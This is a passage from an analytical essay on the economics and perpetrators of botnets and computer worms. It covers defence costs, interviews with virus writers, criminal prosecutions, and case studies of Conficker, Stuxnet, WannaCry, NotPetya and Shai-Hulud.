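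Pressure on payments could also push criminals into other kinds of crime. The fake antivirus programmes stopped abruptly in 2011, after banks, police and researchers froze their transactions and dismantled the Conficker botnet, which distributed the software. Ransomware replaced them as the leading scheme of this kind in 2012 and 2013. CryptoLocker's victims paid in Bitcoin or prepaid vouchers, so card networks couldn't intervene. Criminals who wanted income that banks couldn't block had an obvious reason to switch, though the sequence doesn't prove that the crackdown caused the rise of ransomware. Thomas and colleagues described the evidence that payment disruption has lasting effects as preliminary.

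### What everyone else paid

Criminals' revenue is only a small part of what computer crime costs. Victims lose money and time, and become warier of doing business online. Companies and individuals also spend more on filters, antivirus software and support staff.

In *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (2012), Anderson and colleagues tried to separate criminals' income from the cost of defending against them. They estimated that the botnet behind a third of the world's spam in 2010 earned its owners about $2.7 million, while worldwide spending on spam prevention probably exceeded $1 billion. If the rest of the spam was equally profitable, spammers earned about $8 million in total, and defenders probably spent more than $100 for every dollar spammers earned.

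The ratio shows that a botmaster's income is a poor measure of the harm a botnet causes. The money spent on defences was not necessarily wasted, since such defences had stopped most of Storm's pharmacy emails and spam would presumably have earned much more without them. In a 2019 update, Anderson and colleagues put the cost of purely computer-based crimes at tens of cents per person per year, and the cost of defending against the botnets and other infrastructure behind online crime at tens of dollars. They argued for spending less on precautions and more on catching criminals.

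Indirect costs provide some support for the least-cautious-delegator model that revenue figures can't. Herley and Florêncio compare two people who send fake bank emails. One obtains a hundred passwords per million emails delivered, and the other obtains one. The second earns far less, but a million emails from either sender put about the same burden on mail systems and banks. Since unsuccessful criminals far outnumber successful ones, Herley and Florêncio conclude that the unsuccessful ones probably cause most of the indirect cost.

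That conclusion depends on how many emails each group sends, which they didn't measure. They also cite research showing that a small number of botnets sent most spam, which suggests that well-equipped operators caused much of the burden. The people in their example lack skill, whereas the model concerns people who fail to supervise their software, and an unskilled thief may still supervise every step.

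Total damage before and after 2004 is also hard to compare. The research firm Computer Economics put the worldwide damage from malicious software at $17.5 billion in 2004 and $13.3 billion in 2006, a fall of 24% while criminal botnets were expanding. The firm counted mainly the cost of repairing infected systems and the work and revenue lost while they were down, and it excluded the cost of security products. This method works well for a worm like Sasser, because people notice when their computers stop working, but it misses most of the harm from a bot that quietly steals passwords for a year. The fall may therefore reflect only a shift toward kinds of damage the firm didn't count. A single outbreak can also distort a yearly total, and in their 2019 update Anderson and colleagues had to decide whether to count the losses from NotPetya, a destructive worm they attributed to a state, as cybercrime.

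Recent totals are no easier to compare with these. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, the source of the median loss that Franklin and colleagues used, publishes an annual total of the losses people report to it. The total for 2024, published in April 2025, was $16.6 billion. This figure is sounder than most global estimates because it adds up actual complaints instead of extrapolating from a small survey, although victims may misjudge their losses and many never report them. But more than half of the total came from investment scams and fraudulent business emails, which often involve no botnet.

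## What court cases and interviews show about the people involved

Interviews and court files identify criminal sellers, while market records usually show only what they sold. Many of the people in these interviews and files were younger and earned less than the word "professional" suggests.

### Sarah Gordon's interviews with virus writers

Sarah Gordon, a researcher who later worked at IBM and Symantec, spent years getting to know virus writers before she studied them. She ran a bulletin board, a computer that others could dial into to exchange messages, and attended hackers' conferences. In her doctoral submission, *Changing the Way the World Thinks about Computer Security* (Ford, 2004, under her married name), she wrote that it took about five years to gain access to most of the world's virus writers. She told them she disapproved of what they did, and believed they trusted her more for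 it. A few responded with threats, including one to break her kneecaps.

Gordon's *The Generic Virus Writer* (1994) reported 64 responses: 18 completed surveys, 43 conversations with people who preferred not to fill in the form, and three hostile replies. Gordon guessed that about 100 people had written the viruses then spreading in public, so she may have reached a large share of them. However, she couldn't check that every respondent had written the viruses they claimed, and was sure only about the four she studied in depth: a 16-year-old, an 18-year-old student, an employed adult, and another student who had given up writing viruses.

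Gordon assessed their moral views using a scale by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, which runs from stage 1, obeying rules to avoid punishment, to stage 6, following principles one has chosen for oneself. She asked, for example, whether a man should steal a drug he can't afford to save his dying wife, and gave more weight to their reasons than to their answers. The 16-year-old approved of the theft because it was "for a good cause", which Gordon placed at stage 2. The 18-year-old also approved, but thought the man should be punished if caught, which put him at stage 4.

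Gordon concluded that the young virus writers were morally normal for their ages, while the adult fell below the norm. The finding about the young writers was new to an antivirus industry that tended to regard all virus writers as delinquents. But the scores only weakly support the contrast. According to the paper, most moral judgements of ten-year-olds are at stage 2, so it is a low score for a 16-year-old. The adult scored stage 4, the same as the student, and according to a footnote, stage 4 is typical of adult men.

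The interviewees' comments about their own viruses are more informative. The student, the 16-year-old and the former virus writer all disliked destructive code. The 16-year-old had written some twenty viruses, believed that three or four had spread in public, and felt "almost sorry" for the people they infected. One of his viruses had turned up on a CD-ROM, and he wasn't sure how it got there. He cared somewhat about others but couldn't control his programs once they were out, which matches the dangerous user in the least-cautious-delegator model.

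Hobbyist virus writers rarely mentioned money as a motive. In *Virus Writers*, Gordon (1999) listed curiosity, political protest, rivalry between groups, the wish to belong and declarations of love. One active virus writer told her that the usual excuse of "educational purposes" was a lie, and compared writing viruses to playing tennis or collecting stamps.

Gordon expected most of them to "age out", meaning they would stop as they matured, as many young offenders do. Her follow-up supports this less strongly than its reputation suggests. In 1999 Gordon reported that the 18-year-old student had stopped and the former virus writer had not resumed. She still only expected the youngest to stop, and she had lost touch with the adult. Five years later, Ford wrote that a 1996 study had already shown all three young people ageing out and the adult carrying on, which contradicts Gordon's account.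 The former virus writer had stopped before the research began, so the student is the only one of the four who clearly stopped during it.

Other observers also had the impression that virus writers had short careers. SC Magazine's *Unmasking the authors* reported that most were males aged 14 to 24 who stopped by their mid-twenties, and that teenagers kept replacing them. Some were older, and Gordon knew of one prominent group in 1999 whose average age was 23 and whose oldest member was 33.

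In Gordon's survey, published in 2000, every virus writer said that new laws and prison sentences would make no difference, while antivirus researchers were evenly split. Virus writers had a reason to sound defiant, but she also found that new viruses were discovered no less often after well-publicised arrests. She reasoned that by the time a court passed sentence, the original members of the community had left and the newcomers had little or no connection with the offender. This makes it less likely that the arrest of Sven Jaschan, the German teenager who wrote Sasser, ended the big worm outbreaks by itself.

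In April 2005, Gordon, who had interviewed more than a hundred virus writers, told The Register that it was inaccurate to see virus writing as mainly a way to make money. Her employer, Symantec, was reporting a turn to crime at the time. Ken Dunham of the security firm iDefense took the opposite view to Gordon's in TechNewsWorld's *Profile of a Virus Writer*, saying that the motive was now "criminal profit every time". They were probably describing different people, because the writers Gordon interviewed were willing to talk to a researcher, and somebody running a fraud has good reason to refuse.

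### Two early prosecutions for profit

Jeanson James Ancheta of Downey, California, was 20 when the FBI arrested him in November 2005, in what prosecutors called the first case of its kind in the United States. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Computer Virus Broker Arrested for Selling Armies of Infected Computers* (2005), Ancheta modified a Trojan called rxbot, built botnets with it and advertised them in a chat channel. He tested each order before delivery and supplied a manual with the commands for sending spam or launching attacks.

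Ancheta earned very little from this service. The U.S. Department of Justice's *"Botherder" Dealt Record Prison Sentence for Selling and Spreading Malicious Computer Code* (2006) puts his income from more than 30 sales at about $3,000, or less than $100 per sale. Adware, software that displays advertisements, paid far better. Advertising companies paid affiliates a commission for each installation, and Ancheta installed adware on more than 400,000 computers without their owners' knowledge. He and an accomplice received over $107,000, about 27 cents per computer.

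Ancheta varied the timing of the installations so the advertising companies wouldn't become suspicious, and moved his bots to another server whenever a hosting company discovered what he was doing. But he also let his program infect computers at a naval weapons centre and a Defense Department agency. These infections drew the authorities' attention, according to TechCentral.ie's *Spammer gets five in the slammer* (2006). The judge sentenced him to 57 months in prison, then the longest known term for spreading computer viruses, and told him that his worst enemy was his "intellectual arrogance". He also forfeited more than $60,000 in cash and a BMW.

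Three months later another American, 21-year-old Christopher Maxwell, was sentenced to 37 months in prison for a botnet that had compromised millions of computers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Sentenced for “Botnet” Attack That Impacted Millions* (2006) lists a Seattle hospital among the victims. Maxwell also made money from adware. An adware affiliate earns no more from a hospital's computers than from anyone else's, so the damage to the hospital was presumably a side effect of a program that spread wherever it could.

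The Zotob worm appeared in August 2005 and hit more than 100 American companies, including major news organisations. According to The Register's *Zotob suspects arrested in Turkey and Morocco* (2005), the FBI believed that Farid Essebar, an 18-year-old in Morocco, had written it for Atilla Ekici, a 21-year-old in Turkey. The FBI said it had evidence of payment but did not yet know the amount. Essebar had allegedly also written Mytob, the program on which Zotob was based. Symantec had received 97 variants of Mytob in a single month, and if the allegation was true, some of those variants may have come from one paid teenager.

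Police arrested both men, along with a friend of Essebar's, Achraf Bahloul, 12 days after Zotob's release. The FBI had been investigating Mytob since March without finding its author. The Register reported that Zotob's rapid spread gave investigators the trail they needed, because they could monitor the worm and trace its source. This fits the profit model's prediction that a worm that attracts more attention puts its creators at greater risk of being caught.

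A Moroccan court gave Essebar two years in prison and Bahloul one, according to the FBI. eWeek (2006) reported that Essebar had used the Zotob worm to build botnets for profit, and that what had happened to Ekici was still unknown a year after the arrests. Turkish police had meanwhile detained 16 more people. In eWeek's *Zotob Arrest Breaks Credit Card Fraud Ring*, an FBI spokesman said they were probably connected to card theft but not to the worm. Zotob's author seems to have been a contractor for somebody with criminal contacts, even though the worm looked like an old-fashioned outbreak.

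### GameOver Zeus

Evgeniy Bogachev comes much closer to the popular image of a professional criminal. In June 2014 American prosecutors unsealed charges against the 30-year-old Russian, whom they described as the leader of a gang based in Russia and Ukraine. The gang's program, GameOver Zeus, stole banking passwords and used them to transfer money out of victims' accounts. Prosecutors estimated that it had infected between 500,000 and a million computers and caused losses of more than $100 million. The gang probably earned less than its victims lost, because money mules took a share and banks could reverse some transfers.

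Prosecutors also blamed the gang for the CryptoLocker ransomware. They cited an estimate that victims had paid more than $27 million in its first two months, while media reports suggested it took in about $3 million in total. The estimates are too far apart to establish how much CryptoLocker earned.

GameOver Zeus was much harder to seize than Torpig. Its bots passed orders to one another through a peer-to-peer network, similar to the one Storm's bots had used to look up addresses. If that failed, they turned to a list of domain names that they computed anew each week. To take control, investigators and security firms had to feed false entries into the peer-to-peer network and block the domain names at the same time. The security firm Fox-IT later found that somebody had searched infected computers for Georgian and Ukrainian government secrets, so money may not have been the only purpose.

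Bogachev was careful, but he made at least one ordinary mistake. *Inside the Hunt for Russia's Most Notorious Hacker* (Graff, 2017) reported that investigators traced an email address connected with one of the gang's servers to Russian social media sites, where it was linked to his real name. Russia does not extradite its citizens, and Bogachev has not been tried or sentenced, despite a $3 million reward that the US government announced in 2015.

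### Mirai and the release of its code

Paras Jha, Josiah White and Dalton Norman were 20 or 21 when they pleaded guilty in December 2017 to creating Mirai, a botnet of web cameras, video recorders and routers. Jha had been a student at Rutgers University. He and White ran a small company that sold protection against denial-of-service attacks. Many of their early targets were servers for the game Minecraft. Popular servers earn money from their players, who leave if the game keeps freezing. An attacker could therefore ruin a competitor or create demand for protection.

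Mirai spread by guessing passwords, so it didn't need a newly discovered flaw. An infected device tried random internet addresses until it found another device that accepted remote logins. It then tried ten username and password combinations, chosen at random from a list of 62, most of them factory settings that owners had never changed. If one worked, the device reported the address and password to a server. A separate program then logged in, identified the type of device and installed the right version of Mirai.

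*Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) reconstructs the botnet's growth from seven months of data, including traffic to unused internet addresses and attacks on honeypots. Mirai infected almost 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours. It initially doubled about every 75 minutes, half as fast as Code Red, then settled at 200,000 to 300,000 devices. In September 2016 it hit the KrebsOnSecurity website with 623 gigabits of traffic per second, one of the largest floods recorded at the time.

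At the end of that month, Jha published Mirai's source code on a hackers' forum. In his plea agreement he admitted doing this to create plausible deniability, because if many people had the code, finding it on his computer would be weaker evidence against him. The release also made a powerful attack tool available to anyone who wanted it.

Other people soon built their own versions. Antonakakis and colleagues identified 33 separate groups of control servers. The number of infected devices peaked at about 600,000 in late November, two months after the release. In October, an attack on Dyn, a company that helps browsers find the right address for a website, made Twitter, Netflix and many other sites unreachable for hours. A person who was a minor at the time pleaded guilty in 2020 to taking part and said the intended target was Sony's PlayStation network.

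An employee of a rival company paid Daniel Kaye, a British man, to attack a Liberian telephone company, and Kaye adapted Mirai to do it. In November 2016 his version tried to infect Deutsche Telekom customers' routers. It crashed them instead, and about 900,000 customers lost service. This failure greatly increased the harm Kaye caused, though crashed routers were useless to him. A British court sentenced him to 32 months in prison in January 2019.

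In September 2018, a court in Alaska sentenced Mirai's three original creators to probation and community service, citing their "extraordinary cooperation" with the government, as quoted by KrebsOnSecurity. It also ordered them to pay $127,000 in restitution. Their best-documented income, about 200 bitcoin worth some $180,000 in early 2017, came from click fraud using a later, less notorious botnet of more than 100,000 devices.

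### Rapper Bot, Aisuru and Kimwolf

Programmers have kept building on Mirai's code. One descendant is Rapper Bot, a botnet for hire that American prosecutors charged Ethan Foltz, a 22-year-old from Oregon, with administering in August 2025. It had 65,000 to 95,000 devices, Cybersecurity Dive reported, fewer than half of Mirai's usual number. Yet its attacks often reached two to three terabits per second, at least three times the size of the attack on KrebsOnSecurity in 2016, and the largest may have exceeded six. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Oregon man charged with administering “Rapper Bot” DDoS-for-hire Botnet* reports victims in more than 80 countries.

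Foltz signed a plea agreement on 21 August 2026. According to the local news site Lookout Eugene-Springfield (2026), he accepted in the agreement that he had developed and run Rapper Bot since January 2021, when he would have been 17 or 18. Between April and early August 2025, the botnet carried out at least 370,000 attacks on 18,000 victims, or almost 3,000 attacks a day. Foltz faces up to ten years in prison. He had not yet entered the plea before a judge when the agreement became public.

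Prosecutors say that Foltz and an unidentified partner tried to avoid police attention by never attacking KrebsOnSecurity, a site whose author has exposed many botmasters. But their caution was inconsistent, because Rapper Bot also attacked a US government network and, in March 2025, knocked the social network X offline.

Aisuru soon overtook Rapper Bot. In October 2025 KrebsOnSecurity reported a brief flood of nearly 30 terabits per second, almost fifty times the size of the 2016 attack on the site. That month criminals used Aisuru to start a second botnet, Kimwolf, which could also infect devices such as digital photo frames inside home networks that a firewall would normally protect. KrebsOnSecurity reported that in March 2026 American authorities said Aisuru had issued more than 200,000 attack commands and Kimwolf more than 25,000. But Kimwolf infected over a million devices, according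 to an official statement published by Alaska Native News (2026).

Canadian police arrested Jacob Butler, a 23-year-old from Ottawa, in May 2026 on suspicion of building and running the Kimwolf botnet. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) had named Butler in February after following email addresses, forum registrations and public chat messages, and wrote that the criminal complaint showed he had done little to separate his real identity from his criminal one. Butler is also accused of ordering a "swatting" attack, a false emergency call meant to send armed police to someone's home, against the founder of a security firm that had exposed the flaw Kimwolf used to spread. After the arrest he was held in Canada and faced charges there and in the United States, where the maximum sentence is ten years in prison. No court has yet tested the accusations.

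If the allegations are true, Kimwolf's operator cost some victims more than $1 million and provoked the people best able to identify him. The other main suspect, a 15-year-old in Germany, would be younger than any of Gordon's four subjects.

Teenagers have been suspected of ransomware crimes as well as denial-of-service attacks. When police dismantled the ransomware group KillSec, they arrested a 16-year-old as its suspected administrator and seized five servers and 110 terabytes of stolen data (Waqas, 2026, *KillSec Ransomware Group Dismantled, 16-Year-Old Suspected Admin Arrested*).

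### The dull work behind criminal services

Much of these people's daily work required persistence more than brilliance. Collier, Clayton and colleagues (2020), in *Cybercrime is (often) boring*, interviewed people who provided criminal services and studied their posts on forums and chat channels. They looked especially at booters, websites that charge a small fee to knock someone offline.

A booter's operator has to keep its servers running, replace those that hosting companies shut down, deal with payment problems and answer complaints from customers who expect instant results. The operator also has to keep searching the internet for machines that can amplify an attack, because the old ones keep disappearing. Collier and colleagues compared this work to ordinary system administration. Much of it needs little technical skill, since operators can buy or copy the software. One former operator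 described finding the work unchallenging but too demanding to neglect, losing all motivation after almost a year, and leaving.

Gordon's former virus writer stopped because he was bored and short of time, and paid operators gave similar reasons, which suggests that money did not always turn hobbyists into committed professionals. Income can keep someone going after the novelty has worn off, but pocket money from a booter may not keep a bored 20-year-old running it for long. Collier and colleagues suggested that the authorities could exploit this boredom by making maintenance even more tedious, for example by disrupting servers often enough to wear the operators out.

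The finding applies less well to a gang such as Bogachev's, which could afford to divide up the chores and earned far more. The finding also shows how a service can be reliable without a careful owner. Customers see a working website with prices and a support desk, which looks professional even if the owner is a teenager who forgets to hide an email address.

### Who gets caught

Court records overrepresent the botmasters who were easy to catch. Mikko Hypponen of the antivirus firm F-Secure told InternetNews at the end of 2004 that the police had been arresting "the hobbyists, teenagers — the easy ones", but he most wanted them to catch the people who wrote viruses for money. Police did catch someone motivated by money when they arrested Ancheta a year later, but he too was young and had drawn attention to himself.

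Evidently, few botmasters ended up in court. The FBI announced in *‘Bot Roast II’ Nets 8 Individuals* (2007) that eight people had been indicted, pleaded guilty or been sentenced since June of that year. In 2006, researchers at Johns Hopkins University tracked 192 botnets in just over three months. One person can run several botnets, so the two counts aren't directly comparable.

Whether people get caught depends on where they live as well as how careful they are. Ancheta lived in California and Foltz in Oregon, within easy reach of the FBI. Moroccan and Turkish police were willing to help with the Zotob case. Hypponen said that investigators would sigh when a trail led to countries such as Romania or Belarus, because they expected little cooperation. Bogachev was more careful than Ancheta and also better protected by his location, so care alone can't explain why he is free.

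The bias toward suspects who are easy to find matters less for the largest denial-of-service botnets. Police pursued whoever was behind Mirai, Rapper Bot and Kimwolf because these botnets launched some of the biggest attacks on record. In each case, investigations led to people in their early twenties or younger. Careful older operators may be running smaller botnets undetected, but they do not seem to have built most of the record-breaking ones.

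Court cases may underrepresent the most successful bank thieves. GameOver Zeus caused far greater documented losses than Ancheta's or Essebar's programs, and its leader, Bogachev, never appeared in court. Equally careful thieves who have never been identified would not appear in court files, so the absence of more people like Bogachev is weak evidence that they are rare.

The description "careful professionals" therefore fits Bogachev's gang but few of the others. Ancheta, Jha and Foltz took precautions where their income or freedom seemed to depend on them, and took risks elsewhere. They could also pursue both fun and money. Jha's attacks grew out of a game and a small business built around it, and he could enjoy the power of a record-breaking flood of traffic in September and earn commissions from fake clicks by the following January.

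## Case studies of the most damaging self-spreading programs since 2004

Researchers can analyze a worm whether or not anyone catches its author, so comparing the programs themselves avoids some of the bias in court records. Five worms since 2004 stand out for how far they spread or how much they destroyed: Conficker, Stuxnet, WannaCry, NotPetya and Shai-Hulud. GameOver Zeus and Mirai did comparable harm, but court cases have already shown who was behind them.

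### Conficker

On 23 October 2008 Microsoft released an urgent patch for a hole in Windows that let an attacker run programs on somebody else's computer over the network. According to Porras, Saïdi and Yegneswaran's *A Foray into Conficker's Logic and Rendezvous Points*, Chinese hackers were reportedly already selling a $37.80 tool that exploited the hole. Conficker appeared four weeks after the patch and infected computers whose owners hadn't installed it. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US government based on interviews with 15 of the worm's opponents, cites an estimate that 30% of Windows computers were still unpatched in January 2009.

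Conficker's bots, like Torpig's, computed a daily list of domain names and contacted them for new instructions. But they ran a downloaded file only if it carried a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. Defenders could register the domain names and count the bots that connected, but they couldn't take over the botnet as researchers had done with Torpig.

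A second version, released on 29 December, also spread through USB sticks and weak passwords, and switched off antivirus programs. Its developers used a cryptographic method that had been public for barely two months.

Two mistakes by its developers limited the worm's spread. Because of a bug in the routine that picked addresses to attack, two of the 32 binary digits in an address never changed, so the worm scanned less than a quarter of the internet. The first version also relied on a company's website for a database of where internet addresses are located. When the company moved the file, the worm spread less effectively, and the developers built the database into the next version.

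Conficker's creators showed hardly any concern for others. The first version shut itself down on computers with a Ukrainian keyboard setting and avoided Ukrainian addresses, but analysts suspected this was because its creators lived in Ukraine and wanted to stay within local law. The second version dropped the keyboard check. Porras and colleagues mention a Conficker outbreak in the operating ward of a Sheffield hospital.

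A small company, Support Intelligence, began the defence against Conficker by registering 500 of the worm's domain names a day at its own expense. *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010) describes how Microsoft, security firms, researchers and the operators of .com and other domains then organised what became the Conficker Working Group. Microsoft offered $250,000 for information leading to the conviction of the worm's creators.

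Within weeks, the worm's authors released a new version that generated 50,000 domain names a day across 110 domain endings, many of them belonging to individual countries. Each bot tried only 500 of the names, so about one bot in a hundred would have contacted any single name the group missed that day. The group had less than three weeks to persuade the registries of more than 100 countries to help, and some refused to block anything without a court order. The new version could also pass updates directly from bot to bot, without using domain names. Despite the group's efforts, nearly a million computers received the new version.

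Conficker's creators did little with their botnet. In April 2009 some of the bots received a fake antivirus product and Waledac, a program that sent spam and stole data. The update that installed them deleted itself on 3 May. An earlier attempt to make money may have failed completely. The first version was programmed to make its bots download a file from an affiliate programme for fake antivirus software, and Krebs on Security reported that the programme's website received 83 million requests in twelve hours for a page that did not exist. The requests could instead have been a competitor's attack on the programme.

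In 2011 the police moved against a gang that had taken $72 million from some 960,000 people with fake antivirus software. The FBI reported only "indications" that the gang had used a variant of the Conficker worm, among other methods, to deliver the software, so most of the $72 million may have been unrelated to the worm. The Department of Justice put the total for all the gangs targeted in the same operation at over $74 million.

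Conficker's creators built a huge botnet and left it idle. *Report Details Why the Conficker Botnet Was Abandoned* (Bekker, 2019) summarises the journalist Mark Bowden's explanation that Ukrainian criminals had wanted a platform for theft, but the worm grew so much that the attention made it "too hot to use". Bowden drew on an article in a restricted US government journal and acknowledged that some experts still disagreed. In terms of the profit model, the creators had added so many bots that the expected punishment rose too. But the Working Group was blocking the worm's domain names at the same time, so it is hard to separate the effect of its efforts from that of the creators' fear of arrest. The Rendon Group also records suspicions that the whole botnet was a distraction, or that its creator was waiting for a buyer.

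Conficker's size was as hard to establish as Storm's. By late January 2009 researchers had seen 4.7 million IP addresses infected with the first version and 6.7 million with the second, but in early February fewer than one million were active for the first and fewer than three million for the second. The antivirus firm F-Secure estimated 15 million infected machines at the peak. One member of the Working Group called Conficker "the most dangerous piece of malware we have ever faced", while another researcher pointed out that other programs were doing far more tangible damage. The group kept Conficker's creators from using most of the botnet but never managed to clean the infected computers, and up to 500,000 were still infected in 2019.

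### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, which was designed to damage machinery, used the same Windows hole as Conficker and four others that Microsoft had not yet patched. An antivirus company in Belarus reported it in June 2010, and later analysis pointed to Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, where thousands of centrifuges spin uranium gas at high speed. The New York Times reported in 2012 that the United States and Israel had built Stuxnet, but neither government has officially confirmed this. Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier* estimated that five to ten core developers, not counting testers and managers, worked on it for about six months.

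The computers that program industrial controllers are rarely connected to the internet, so Stuxnet had to reach them by USB stick and through local networks, then act without instructions. It was therefore built to check for a particular model of Siemens controller with a particular communications module, connected to at least 33 devices that regulate motor speed, made by an Iranian or a Finnish manufacturer. If any of this was missing, it left the controller's program unchanged.

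On a matching controller, Stuxnet monitored the motors for about 13 days to confirm that they ran at between 807 and 1,210 turns a second (hertz). It then raised the speed to 1,410 hertz for 15 minutes before returning it to normal. About 27 days later, it spent 50 minutes slowing the motors to 2 hertz and speeding them up again. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, calculated that 1,410 hertz was close to the speed at which the rotors would fly apart. Stuxnet also hid its changes from anyone inspecting the controller, so engineers would probably have blamed the centrifuges, which often broke anyway.

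*More on Stuxnet* (Schneier on Security, 2013) reports an estimate that well over half of Stuxnet's development cost went into hiding the attack, including the cost of a working copy of a group of centrifuges running on real uranium gas.

Several features limited the worm's spread. It stopped infecting computers after 24 June 2012. A copy on a USB stick deleted itself once it had infected three computers, and a computer infected for more than 21 days no longer copied the worm to new sticks. The worm also did not infect a computer if it found a certain number stored in the Windows settings.

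Even so, Symantec counted about 100,000 infected computers by the end of September 2010, roughly 40% of them outside Iran. Its researchers traced a sample of 12,000 infections back to ten initial ones, at five organisations with a presence in Iran. The limit of three computers per stick did little to stop the spread, because each of those computers could infect more sticks. If each computer infected only one more stick, there would be 3 new infected computers in the first round, 9 in the second and 27 in the third. The makers may have accepted the stray infections in order to get a copy into a plant they couldn't reach directly.

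Because Stuxnet checked for its target, most of the other owners only had to clean up their machines. But the checks were not a complete safeguard. Although the worm's developers had modelled Natanz in detail, they released it with an unfinished second attack on a larger Siemens controller. Symantec found that if such a controller stored data under a certain number, Stuxnet could accidentally alter three values there and might disrupt whatever the controller was running.

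Stuxnet's makers also seem to have become less careful as the operation went on. *Stuxnet 0.5*, by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, describes an earlier version that was in circulation by November 2007 and spread only through the project files that engineers use to program Siemens controllers. That version attacked the centrifuges by closing valves. In *To Kill a Centrifuge*, Langner (2013) considers that attack about ten times as complex as the later one, and argues that the makers relaxed their secrecy in 2008 and 2009, when they realised they were running the first field experiment with a new kind of weapon. He presents this motive as speculation, but the change in how the worm spread is documented.

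It is uncertain how much damage Stuxnet did at Natanz. Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges there in late 2009 or early 2010, more than a tenth of those installed. The speeds in Stuxnet's code closely match that type of centrifuge, but Albright and colleagues could not confirm that the plant used the two makes of motor controller the worm searched for, and bad parts could also have caused the breakages. The plant's output of enriched uranium rose over the same months, though it stayed well below what the centrifuges were designed to produce.

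Outsiders could not have counted on the worm's makers to stop it. The worm connected to two servers, and defenders redirected their domain names after it was discovered. The makers could then no longer control it through those servers, and its end date was still almost two years away.

### WannaCry

WannaCry spread around the world on 12 May 2017. It encrypted the files on Windows computers and demanded $300 in bitcoin, later $600. Within days it had hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. In England it disrupted at least 81 of the health service's 236 hospital and ambulance trusts, according to the National Audit Office. The health service estimated that it had cancelled some 19,000 appointments as a result.

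The worm spread quickly because it used EternalBlue, an exploit that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had developed for spying. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained the exploit and published it in April 2017. Microsoft had patched the flaw it exploited a month earlier. The Washington Post reported that the NSA had used the exploit for more than five years and told Microsoft about the flaw only after learning of the theft.

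Earlier versions of WannaCry show how much the EternalBlue exploit contributed. They had circulated since February 2017 and used stolen passwords to spread inside a network. Only a few organisations noticed them. WannaCry became a global emergency after its developers added EternalBlue to much the same program.

Before encrypting anything, WannaCry tried to contact a long, meaningless domain name that nobody had registered. If it got an answer, it stopped. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, registered the name on the afternoon of the attack to track infections, and later found that doing so had halted most of the outbreak. Many analysts think WannaCry's creators meant the check to detect research laboratories, where test systems often answer every request, though they may have intended it as an off-switch.

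The ransom collection was also poorly designed. Every victim had to pay into one of three bitcoin addresses, so the attackers could not reliably tell who had paid. News spread that paying did not bring files back. The addresses took in roughly $140,000, less than a dollar per infected computer.

In December 2017 the White House blamed North Korea for WannaCry and put its cost in the billions of dollars. The following year, the US Justice Department charged a North Korean programmer, Park Jin Hyok, and accused the group behind the worm of the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures and the theft of $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank. North Korea denies involvement. If the charges are right, the group had the patience and skill to rob a central bank, so its carelessness with WannaCry didn't come from a general lack of ability.

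Criminals were also quietly using EternalBlue, the exploit that WannaCry used to spread. The security firm Proofpoint found that a program called Adylkuzz had been spreading with it since at least early May. Adylkuzz mined cryptocurrency on infected computers and blocked further attacks through the same vulnerability, which kept competitors out and probably protected some of those computers from WannaCry.

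### NotPetya

On 27 June 2017, NotPetya arrived through an update to M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many companies in Ukraine used to file their taxes. The attackers had broken into the software maker's systems months earlier. Once inside a company, NotPetya spread with EternalBlue and a second leaked NSA exploit. It also collected passwords from the memory of infected computers, so one unpatched machine could give it access to hundreds of patched ones.

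NotPetya was built to destroy data. It displayed a ransom demand, but the "personal key" on the screen was a random string that could not be used to recover files. Users could protect a single computer by creating a file with a certain name beforehand, but there was no kill switch to stop the whole outbreak, like the one Marcus Hutchins had activated against WannaCry.

NotPetya spread mainly within company networks, which carried it across borders. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 45,000 computers and 4,000 servers, and put its losses at up to $300 million. A hospital group in Pennsylvania lost important computer systems for about a week. The Russian oil company Rosneft also reported an attack on the day of the outbreak.

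The antivirus firm ESET found that the back door in M.E.Doc collected the official registration number of each company using the software. The attackers therefore knew exactly whose network they had entered and could have limited the attack to particular Ukrainian organisations.

The United States and Britain attributed NotPetya to the Russian military in February 2018, and in October 2020 American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over this and other attacks. Russia denies responsibility. The indictment cites losses of nearly $1 billion at just three victims. The better-known total of $10 billion comes from a White House assessment that Tom Bossert, a former homeland security adviser, confirmed to Wired. The method behind that total is not public, so it deserves the same caution as other government totals, but the losses at those three victims alone make a total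 in the billions plausible.

### Shai-Hulud

Shai-Hulud, named after the giant worms in the novel *Dune*, spreads through software packages, ready-made code that programmers download and build into their own products. It appeared in September 2025 on npm, the main public library of packages for the programming language JavaScript.

When a programmer installed an infected package, a script searched the computer for passwords and access tokens, which let programs log in to other services. The script published what it found in a public folder on GitHub, a website where programmers store code. If it found a token for npm, it also published infected versions of the programmer's own packages, which spread the infection to anyone who installed them. The US cybersecurity agency CISA reported more than 500 affected packages.

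A second version in November ran earlier in the installation process and left stolen data in more than 25,000 GitHub repositories. If it could neither steal a useful token nor spread, it tried to delete the user's files. The cryptocurrency company Trust Wallet later linked the November outbreak to a theft of about $8.5 million from its customers. No reliable total exists for other victims' losses.

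Publishing the stolen keys meant that the worm's authors did not need to run a server that someone could seize, but it also showed defenders where to look and let any other criminal copy the keys. The worm depended on tokens that npm and GitHub could cancel, so the companies had a way to contain it that Conficker's opponents lacked.

Researchers who analysed the two outbreaks of 2025 did not identify the authors and could not establish that the same people were behind both. Based on comments and emojis in the code, the security firm Palo Alto Networks judged with moderate confidence that a language model had helped write part of the September version. This gives little indication of how experienced the authors were.

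### The five programs side by side

| | Conficker | Stuxnet | WannaCry | NotPetya | Shai-Hulud (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makers | Probably Ukrainian criminals | Reportedly the US and Israel | North Korean group, according to the US | Russian military intelligence, according to the US | Unidentified |
| Operational care | High, with some bugs | Very high, but declining | Low | High in preparation, little control after release | Mixed |
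| Care for others | Almost none | Considerable, though stray infections accepted | None apparent | None apparent | None apparent |
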